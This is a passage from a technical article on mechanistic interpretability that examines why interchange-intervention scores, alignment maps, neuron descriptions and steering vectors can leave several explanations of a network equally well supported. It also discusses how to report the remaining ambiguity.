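4. Do the same in the algorithm. V₁ is true in the source and V₂ is true in the base, so the algorithm answers "true".

The answers differ, so the algorithm is not a causal abstraction of the network under this pairing. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Of the 16 pairs of base and source, only the one above fails for h₁, so the IIA is 94%, even though h₁ mixes both inputs.

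### Learning which direction to swap

The algorithm is fine, but individual neurons are the wrong units to swap. The weighted sum 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁ exactly, and swapping this sum instead of h₁ gives the predicted answer for all 16 pairs.

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions automatically. For a single direction u of length 1, the swap changes the base activations to

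h′ = h_base + [u · (h_source − h_base)] u.

This replaces the part of the base activations that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. DAS starts from a random direction, performs many swaps, and adjusts u by gradient descent to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights don't change. For variables that need more than one dimension, DAS learns several perpendicular directions and swaps them together.

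Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that first checks each pair separately reached an IIA of 100%, compared with at most 73% when they swapped whole neurons. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near the chance level of 50%.

Their second network was a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The variable "the first word entails the second" again reached an IIA of 100%. But when they split the directions they had found into two groups, one group carried the identity of the first word and the other that of the second, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. They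 found no stored identities when they analyzed the first network in the same way.

DAS allows only rotations of the activation space. This restriction matters because unrestricted alignment maps can fit almost any algorithm to any network, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves.

### Why a false explanation can score 98%

Correlated concepts cause trouble for swaps too. Suppose a network reports whether a photograph shows a train by copying the value of one unit, which is on for exactly the photographs with a train. A researcher proposes that the unit carries "tracks" and that the output reports its value. Drawing base and source photographs from the 1,000 in the worked example gives these results:

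| Source photograph | Share of sources | Output after the swap | Prediction of "train" | Prediction of "tracks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train and tracks | 19% | yes | yes | yes |
| only train | 1% | yes | yes | no |
| only tracks | 1% | no | no | yes |
| neither | 79% | no | no | no |

The base photograph makes no difference, because the output depends only on the unit. "Tracks" predicts wrongly only when the source is discordant, so its IIA is 98%. In general, if the true explanation is always right and the output simply reports the unit's value,

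IIA of the false explanation = 1 − (share of swaps with a discordant source).

The 1,000 photographs allow a million swaps, but this doesn't make the evidence stronger, because all 20,000 failures come from the same 20 source photographs. If the concepts are fully aliased, there are no failures and both explanations score 100%. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can't distinguish the explanations either. A search for a "tracks" direction would score at least 98%, since it could choose the train unit.

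When the true explanation is imperfect, a weaker rule still holds: two explanations' scores can differ by at most the share of swaps on which their predictions differ. That share may be smaller than the share of discordant sources. Suppose the network answers "yes" only for trains photographed in daylight, using a separate unit for daylight, and half the photographs were taken at night. A swap into a night-time photograph then produces "no" whatever the source shows, so the false explanation scores 99%. Testing it requires both a discordant source and a base where the difference can change the output, which here means a daylight photograph.

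A high IIA must also be compared with a baseline. In the original example, a unit that later layers ignore would still score 68% as a supposed train unit, because base and source agree about trains that often. Testing only pairs for which the network's normal answers differ lowers the ignored unit's score to 0%. This exposes units that do nothing, but it barely helps with aliased concepts, because the false explanation "tracks" still scores 97% for the real train unit.

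In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested four algorithms that Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, might use to decide whether a price lies between two bounds. All four solve the task perfectly, so their ordinary answers can't show which one the model uses, but swaps can. An algorithm that checks the lower bound reached an IIA of 0.90, and one that checks both bounds separately reached 0.86. Two others, which use the midpoint of the range or the range as a whole, reached 0.70 and 0.72. The baseline matters for these last two scores because random directions already gave about 0.60 for the same algorithms.

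### Choosing pairs that disagree

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines IIA as an average over a probability distribution of interventions. The researcher chooses this distribution, and it need not match how often each kind of input occurs. In the railway example, the researcher could draw sources equally from the four rows of the table. "Train" would still score 100%, but "tracks" would fall to 50%, and "train or tracks" and "train and tracks" would each fall to 75%.

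If the sample contained only discordant sources, "tracks" would score 0%, but "no tracks" would score 100%, as in a reversed test set. The sample therefore needs some ordinary sources too.

The choice of source inputs can change what the test measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, discusses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". If the source input replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than whether it produces the right name in the first place. The benchmark therefore fixes the input pairs in advance so that it tests every method on the same ones.

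### Checking that other attributes stay the same

If the output can reflect several concepts, we can also check that swapping one leaves the others unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that tests both for the intended change and for unwanted changes to other concepts. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, whose attributes are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

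Suppose someone claims that a feature carries a city's continent. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the feature's value from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". The researcher then repeats the swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". This gives two scores:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value.
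- Iso (for isolation) is the share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value.

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. Iso helps with correlated attributes because it detects features that carry more than the attribute they are labeled with. Suppose a feature carries the country, and later layers infer the language from it. If the feature were labeled "language", it would do well on Cause, but the same swap would also make the model output that Paris is in Japan, so the feature would fail on Iso.

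Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) is their own variant, which trains the directions on both Cause and Iso. These are some of the overall scores, in percent:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| swapping the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that changed nothing would score at least about 50, because its Iso would be near 100 and its Cause at least 0. The sparse autoencoder did no better than that, and even MDAS was far from perfect. Mueller and colleagues later tested other tasks and mostly newer models, and they also found that DAS did best and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons.

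Some attributes remained entangled under every method Huang and colleagues used, particularly country with language and latitude with longitude. This doesn't necessarily mean the methods failed. If the model derives the language from the country, a perfect country swap *should* change the language too, but Iso counts that change as an error. This is again the difference between direct and total effects. For country and continent, the test can even require a city to be in both Japan and Europe, which is impossible.

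RAVEL doesn't need discordant inputs in the usual sense, because it uses separate questions for each attribute. One could do the same with a captioning network, even if every available photograph shows both a train and tracks or neither. Replacing a unit's activation on a kitchen photograph with its activation on a railway photograph might add "train" to the caption but not "tracks". This would be good evidence about what later layers use the unit for, but it wouldn't show whether trains or tracks activate it.

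### Testing descriptions written in words

An automated description of a neuron is a claim about what activates it, but people may also rely on the description when they edit a model. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) therefore tested both uses in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, starting with 300 chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own evaluation.

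For the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed words that fit each description, and Huang and colleagues placed them in sentences. They also collected text that activated each neuron. Only 64% of the inputs that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the inputs that activated a neuron fit its description (recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

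The original scores were so much higher because rare discordant inputs hardly affected them. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoid this by sampling test sentences from the description, so about half of the sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description contain "2001".

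This method finds inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. A large corpus was also searched for text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description, though this search can miss rare cases.

The intervention test used tasks whose answer depends on the described concept. If a neuron represents years, swapping its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". The test also swapped groups of neurons, after ranking the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the concept. On every task except numbers, the highest-ranked neurons had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects.

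Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour as predicted in any of the tasks, although swapping every neuron in a layer could have a strong effect. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence against a description of what activates a neuron, because the description may be right while the neuron is only one of hundreds that carry the same information. But the result is a strong reason not to use these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit.

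### Sorting inputs by where an explanation works

An average such as 98% doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find them:

1. Keep the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find the best unit or direction for the proposed explanation, for instance with DAS.
3. Swap activations between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and link the pair if both swaps give the predicted output. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Remove it and repeat if necessary.
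4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

For the false explanation "tracks", two photographs are linked only if neither is discordant, so the 980 ordinary photographs form one group. With the 98% tolerance, the group can also include nine discordant photographs, which leaves out the other 11. Those 11 show toy trains on carpets and empty railway lines, so looking through them could reveal an unlabelled confound, as long as the concepts are not fully aliased.

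Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on a version of GPT-2 that they trained to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are each true half the time. They deliberately started with the incomplete explanation that a certain direction carries the final answer. This explanation had an IIA of about 0.78, although the direction carried only c.

A short calculation gives nearly the same score. If the swap replaces only c, the prediction fails when c is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "a and b". This happens in ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ ≈ 19% of swaps, so the expected IIA is 81%.

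The method sorted the inputs by whether "a and b" was true. When it is false, the answer equals c, so a direction for c looks like a direction for the answer. The groups therefore revealed the missing variable, "a and b". Adding it and repeating the procedure recovered the whole algorithm.

One existing explanation of how Gemma-2-2B retrieves facts from a list of ten sentences, such as who filled which cup, is that the model uses the sentence's position in the list. When this explanation was tested by swapping activations, only 24% of all pairs were linked, but it worked well for the first three sentences and the last one. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features could pick out new inputs on which the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 98%.

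High scores within a group can still be misleading. Li and colleagues used MDAS to look for a direction that carries a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, but its IIA on new cities was only 14.3%. Sorting produced a group of mostly English-speaking cities and a group of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the direction preserves some coarse information about language. But a swap between two cities that share a language should change nothing, so a direction with no effect would also pass. Such a direction would fail on swaps between cities with different languages, so sorting would still group cities by language, and the largest groups would be the most common languages. Only swaps between languages can show that the direction carries language, and most of those failed.

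## Why a perfect causal score can leave several explanations

The false explanation "tracks" scored 98% on activation swaps because only a few photographs could contradict it. This ambiguity comes from the data, so more discordant photographs would resolve it. Ambiguity can also come from the test that an explanation has to pass. With some tests, incompatible explanations pass even after the researcher has tried every possible input, and making the concepts vary independently doesn't remove this ambiguity.

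### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of ambiguity on networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The data contained all four combinations of the two bits, so the inputs were not aliased.

The search for explanations used two methods. The first starts from a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces the network's answers on its own. An interpretation then assigns a logical operation to each neuron in the circuit. This method found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

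The second way is to start from an algorithm and look for parts of the network that behave like the algorithm's variables under swaps. XOR has several algorithms. One computes "a or b" and "a and b" and checks that only the first is true, and another computes "only a" and "only b" and checks whether either is true. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings from two rival algorithms onto the same network.

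Some of these explanations may differ only in naming. For example, a neuron might compute "or" if we read high activation as "true", but "neither" if we read it as "false". With five such neurons, relabelling alone would give 32 versions of one interpretation. But relabelling can't explain the 85 circuits, because they consist of different components.

The counts grew quickly with the width of the network's two hidden layers. Between the smallest and largest networks, the median rose from 38 to about 910,000 for one kind of explanation and from 8 to about 3,700 for another. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered the counts, though Méloux and colleagues tried at most four.

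They also trained networks on skewed inputs, where some combinations were more common than others. This changed the number of circuits that fit, but not the number of algorithms or mappings. So at least in these networks, most of the ambiguity did not depend on the input distribution.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

The choice of alignment map, which translates activations into the variables of an explanation, can make the criterion far more permissive. Consider again the layer with two activations, where the first is 1 for photographs with a train and the second is 1 for photographs with tracks. Suppose the network answers "yes" when the first activation is 1 and ignores the second. Under a deliberately odd explanation, the network computes T, whether there are tracks, and D, whether exactly one of the two concepts is present, and answers "yes" if T and D differ.

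| Photograph | Activations | T | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train and tracks | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| only train | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| only tracks | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | no |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |

The network never computes D, but the explanation passes every swap if the map can be any reversible function. Suppose the base photograph shows only a train and the source shows both a train and tracks. Replacing D with its source value gives T = 0 and D = 0, so the explanation predicts "no". The map translates this pair back into the activations (0, 0), and the network also outputs "no". Every combination of T and D has a row in the table, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Varying trains and tracks independently makes no difference, because the table already includes all four combinations.

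Sutter and colleagues prove that this works for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
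5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the map acting as a huge lookup table. By the second assumption, the activations determine which input the network received, so the map can compute the value of any variable the algorithm uses. A swap may produce a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. The map translates each such combination into activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and each combination can have its own because there are countably many combinations and uncountably many suitable activations.

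These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are still random. The third can fail for models with very large vocabularies, although they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

A lookup table might exist in theory but be impossible to learn from examples. Researchers tested this by training flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which could not do the task. They also did well on the two smallest trained models, which cannot do it either.

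These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They probably occur because random weights still preserve the information in the sentence, and the map can learn the rest.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

A natural reply is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. In the largest Pythia model, a flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

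The restriction also rules out the explanation with T and D, at least for swaps along a single direction. Swapping D from a tracks-only photograph into one with neither concept should produce "yes", so it must raise the first activation from 0 to above the threshold for "yes". Swapping D from a photograph with both concepts into one with only a train should produce "no", so it must lower that activation from 1 to below the threshold. But source and base differ by the same amount in both cases, so the swap makes the same change to the activations each time, and one change can't both raise and lower the first activation.

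However, restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores each variable in its own directions (the linear representation hypothesis). Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this, including recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) that store sequences in a non-linear form. A low score from a linear map could therefore mean that the explanation is false or that the network represents the variable differently. Swaps with linear maps can't distinguish these cases, because they rely on the hypothesis. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may add something the model doesn't do.

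Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's IIA fell to a low level, which suggests it had partly memorised the names. But this test would not rule out the explanation with T and D, because that map works on any new photograph.

Linear maps seem a sensible default because they can do little of the computing themselves. If a non-linear map scores much higher, the extra accuracy needs separate evidence. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

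### A direction that works without being used

Even a linear swap can succeed for a misleading reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x through three neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Now suppose someone claims that the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ carries x, and tests this with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

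1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5).
2. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as the claim predicts.

The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. The direction takes its information about x from h₁ and its effect on the output from h₂, although neither neuron normally carries x to the output. More data can't reveal this, because h₂ is 0 on all possible inputs. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ with their source values does reveal it, because this gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

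Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report a case in GPT-2. They applied DAS to sentences like the one in which John gives something to Mary. In one MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately), they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, although that layer contributes very little to the task. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that exchange information.

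The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact in a model's output by making a small change to one layer's weights, even when that layer does not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it could also work through a dormant connection.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the test and the word "illusion". The test splits a direction into a part that the output weights map to zero and a remaining part, then swaps along the remaining part alone. If the effect is much smaller, the direction is supposed to be an illusion. But in the copying network, the effect also shrinks for h₃, even though h₃ is clearly the right answer.

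The objection depends on a detail. Wu and colleagues swap along the second part at its original length, which is less than 1. They mention that the original implementation rescales it to length 1 and expect this to make the problem worse. In this network, it removes the problem for h₃, but it also makes the test useless:

| Output after swapping 5 into 1 | h₃ | Halfway between h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|
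| whole direction | 5 | 5 |
| part the output reads, original length | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| part the output reads, rescaled to length 1 | 5 | 5 |

The good direction looks worse than the illusory one unless we rescale, in which case both pass. This suggests that the test can't identify the right direction in this example, though it provides little evidence about larger networks with many outputs.

The second objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues point out that the directions in MLP layers had an IIA of only 0.0% to 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two names. That gap can shrink considerably without changing which name scores higher. So the GPT-2 result shows that such a direction can influence the output, but it is not a case of a false explanation with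 a near-perfect score.

The deeper disagreement is about what the network does. Since 2h₂ equals (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), the output can also be written as

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x.

In this description, the network adds the input, subtracts it and adds it again, and the disputed direction is one of these terms. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the network, and note that linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers would hold pairs of signals that cancel exactly.

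Swapping the disputed direction and swapping h₃ alone both produce activations that no input produces, (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5) respectively, so rejecting the disputed direction for that reason would also rule out h₃. A better reason to prefer h₃ is that its connection to the output carries information whenever the network runs, whereas the connection from h₂ does so only after an intervention. This difference matters if the goal is to find where a model normally keeps a piece of information, but either direction works if the goal is only to control the output.

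Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. The original paper also reports a successful case, a direction for the same information in the residual stream (the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to). The paper supports this case with swaps and with experiments on how other components write and read that direction.

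### Are steering directions unique?

Steering raises the same question in a different form. To make a model more polite, researchers typically subtract its average activations on rude prompts from those on polite ones, then add a multiple α of the resulting vector v to the activations. If the model becomes more polite, it is tempting to call v "the politeness direction". Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't justify this. For small changes,

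output ≈ original output + αJv,

where the matrix J gives the effect of each activation on each output. If the outputs ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ will do, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well.

The algebra is correct, but J changes from prompt to prompt, and the argument holds only if some direction has no effect on the outputs for any prompt. Such a direction may not exist. A model with about 4,000 activations in a layer may have 50,000 outputs, so every direction could affect at least one output.

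Venkatesh and Kurapath support their case by measuring how activations vary across 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found notable variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions, depending on the layer. But with one set of activations per prompt, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 dimensions in any model. More importantly, a model's outputs may depend on a direction that never varies, as the copying network's outputs depend on h₂. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions without notable variation are the same as those that don't affect the outputs.

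In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction, perpendicular to v, to steering vectors for traits such as formality, politeness and truthfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, classifiers that score text for a trait usually found only small differences between the text produced with the original and altered vectors. But for truthfulness and agreeableness, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to noisier classifiers for these traits.

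The added direction shifted the models' raw scores for the next token by 54% to 105% as much as steering itself did, which suggests that it does affect the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was smaller than the distance between the effects of v and of an unrelated random vector, with a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen, but a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, would be expected if every direction affected the output equally. This is because the first comparison changes the activations by one vector, and the second by the difference between two perpendicular vectors of the same length, which is √2 times as long.

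The experiment shows that vectors with different effects on the output can get similar scores for a trait, so a high score does not single out one of them. This is narrower than the theory, which concerns vectors that no measurement of the output could separate because they differ only in a direction that does not affect it. A more detailed measurement of the output could separate the vectors in the experiment.

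An earlier version of the paper listed four conditions, each of which was said to make steering directions unique, apart from their scale and order:

- The underlying traits are statistically independent and do not follow normal distributions. (Two independent normal factors can be rotated into two others, as in the example with a and b.)
- The true steering vector has only a few non-zero entries, and the researcher measures its effect on enough outputs.
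- The researcher observes the trait in several environments, and the misleading correlations change between them while the trait's own signal stays the same.
- The direction in one layer has a known relation to the direction in the next.

The revised version drops this list and says that its experiments do not test whether such constraints restore uniqueness. The third condition, much like crossing, addresses ambiguity from the data, but it can't help with a direction that the outputs ignore in every environment. The other conditions narrow the choice by assuming something about the model, so the result depends on how well that assumption holds.

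### Possible tie-breakers

If several explanations pass, one could choose the simplest, but this requires a definition of simplicity. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates four definitions of a minimal circuit with a small network that combines five components with XOR. The first component alone gives the right answer, and the other four form two pairs whose members cancel each other. The smallest circuit therefore has one component. But a search that removes one component at a time may keep all five, because removing one member of a pair leaves the other uncancelled.

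Simplicity also depends on the units, so an explanation that looks simple in one set of units may look very complicated in another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), circuits built from the neurons inside MLP layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits of similar quality built from the layers' outputs.

Even with an agreed definition, the smallest circuit may not be the right explanation. If two components each carry the answer, there are two smallest circuits, and a true account would mention both. Training allows this redundancy because it rewards correct answers and does not usually penalise unneeded components. Always picking the simplest candidate gives a unique explanation, but the choice is as arbitrary as breaking ties alphabetically unless there is reason to think the network itself is simple.

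*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) tried to simplify small networks that learned Boolean tasks by using training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights. These methods were only weakly related to having a unique circuit. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues had also found.

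Harder tasks seem to leave fewer explanations. In the same study, networks trained on simpler tasks had more redundant circuits, which fits the finding that learning several operations reduces the number of explanations. A plausible reason is that a network with more to learn has less spare capacity for duplicate circuits. Large language models learn far more tasks than these networks, but they are also far wider. Nobody can list all their circuits, so it isn't known which effect is larger.

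The most promising option is to require several kinds of evidence. A second test helps only if the surviving explanations predict different results on it. In the copying network, another thousand swaps along the same direction would not help, but a single swap of h₁ and h₂ together reveals the dormant connection. For an alignment map, further tests could include new inputs and a comparison with a network with random weights.

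Comparing internal representations may also provide evidence. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat a match with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, and test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, and check whether one model's representations are as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants. A score near 1 means similarity doesn't distinguish the two models, and a score near 0 means it does.

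They tested this on models that detect whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the models from six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01.

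In principle, a researcher could build a reference model for each rival explanation and see which model the network resembles. For pretrained models, though, Sun and Toneva need to know which components belong to the circuit before they can alter the rest. If a network has dozens of perfect circuits, the result may depend on which one the researcher starts from.

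## How to report that several explanations remain

If several explanations pass every available test, a single label misleads the reader, but labelling methods return only the highest-scoring concept by default. Yan and colleagues' Bootstrap Explanation procedure returns a set of concepts instead.

### Resampling the probing data

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary between samples when only one sample is available. Yan and colleagues apply it to labels as follows:

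1. Draw a new dataset from the probing data at random, with replacement and of the same size. Some inputs will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the concept it chooses.
3. Repeat until there are 100 recorded concepts.
4. Sort these concepts by how often they occur. Starting with the most frequent, add concepts to the set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

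The procedure works with any labelling method. It can also add little computing time, because the network has to process each input only once. In one test, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time.

Yan and colleagues tried it with Network Dissection and with CLIP-Dissect, which estimates the concept labels using a model trained on images and captions. The table gives the average share of runs in which a neuron's most frequent concept came first, and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of the runs.

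| Image network | Network Dissection: top share | Concepts needed | CLIP-Dissect: top share | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

The number of candidate explanations depends heavily on the labelling method. For ViT-B/16, most labels appear nearly certain under one method, while about six candidates per neuron remain under the other.

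Resampling works well when the ambiguity comes from chance. For example, the rarely active unit is on for 10% of images with a train and 1% of those without. In many samples of 1,000 photographs, it is off for all 20 that show only a train or only tracks, so "train" and "tracks" tie. But the numbers of train-only and tracks-only photographs vary across resamples, so each label ranks first about equally often and both enter the set.

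### When the set is too small

Resampling can't add a kind of photograph that is missing from the data. If every photograph shows both a train and tracks or neither, the two labels tie in all 100 runs, so a program that breaks ties alphabetically reports a set containing only "tracks". Breaking ties at random would return both labels, and recording every tied concept would do so reliably. Neither change helps if the true explanation is a confound that nobody labelled.

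A small number of discordant photographs can also produce false confidence. Suppose three of the 1,000 are discordant, and the unit agrees with "tracks" on all of them. A resample misses all three only about 5% of the time. Even with random tie-breaking, "tracks" wins 97 or 98 of the 100 runs on average, so the set will usually contain only "tracks". Yet if the unit's agreement on each discordant photograph were a coin toss, it would agree with the same concept on all three a quarter of the time.

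Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. Like their convergence bound, it assumes that this concept is among the candidates and leads every other candidate by a positive gap, so it doesn't cover fully aliased concepts. It also depends on p, the chance that a single run picks a wrong concept. The convergence bound gives an upper limit on p, but for "train" and "tracks" in the 1,000 photographs, that limit exceeds 1 for both accuracy and IoU, so it doesn't constrain p.

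The proof also wrongly treats the 100 resamples as independent trials. The probability p describes fresh samples from the source, whereas the resamples all come from one dataset and share its sampling error. Suppose that the unit really fits "train" better, agreeing with it on 60% of the discordant photographs in the source. If a sample contains three such photographs, there is about a 6% chance (0.4³) that all three favour "tracks", in which case nearly every resample will favour it too. Of 100 fresh samples with three discordant photographs each, about 65 would favour "train", so "train" would almost certainly enter the set.

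The published formula also seems to contain an error. For K runs, of which the set covers k, it gives

The probability that the set contains the right concept is at least Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to K − k − 1.

If the set covers all 100 runs, this sum has no terms and the guarantee is zero, although covering more runs should make the set safer. The right concept can be missing from the set only if at least k runs were wrong, so the sum should go up to k − 1. With p = 5% and k = 95, this correction raises the guarantee from 44% to almost 100%, but the higher figure would hold only if the runs were independent.

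The set is therefore best read as a measure of how stable a label is on the available data. A report should give the set alongside the number of discordant inputs for each close rival. A researcher can compute that number from the concept labels alone, before running the network.

### Comparison with randomised networks

A label can be stable even if it reflects nothing the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested.

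The paper proposes a similar check for interpretability methods. The researcher replaces the network's weights with random ones, repeats the whole analysis, and records how well the best explanation fits. After doing this for B randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks whose explanation fits at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

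In one experiment, linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive from BERT's activations. At every layer, the probes did much better than chance. However, no layer's results differed significantly from those for 100 randomised BERTs, because random layers preserve much of the information in the words they receive. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers gave better results than the randomised networks.

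Researchers can use other comparisons to answer other questions. For example, randomising only some of the layers can show whether the result depends on what those layers learned. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report which comparison they chose.

This test can't separate aliased concepts. If no unit in 20 randomised networks reached an IoU above 0.3 with any concept, "train" (IoU 1) and "tracks" (IoU 0.905) would both get the lowest possible p-value. This would be good evidence that training produced a unit related to railways, but it wouldn't favour either label.

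### Would another analyst report the same thing?

Researchers also make many choices that readers of the final label never see. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

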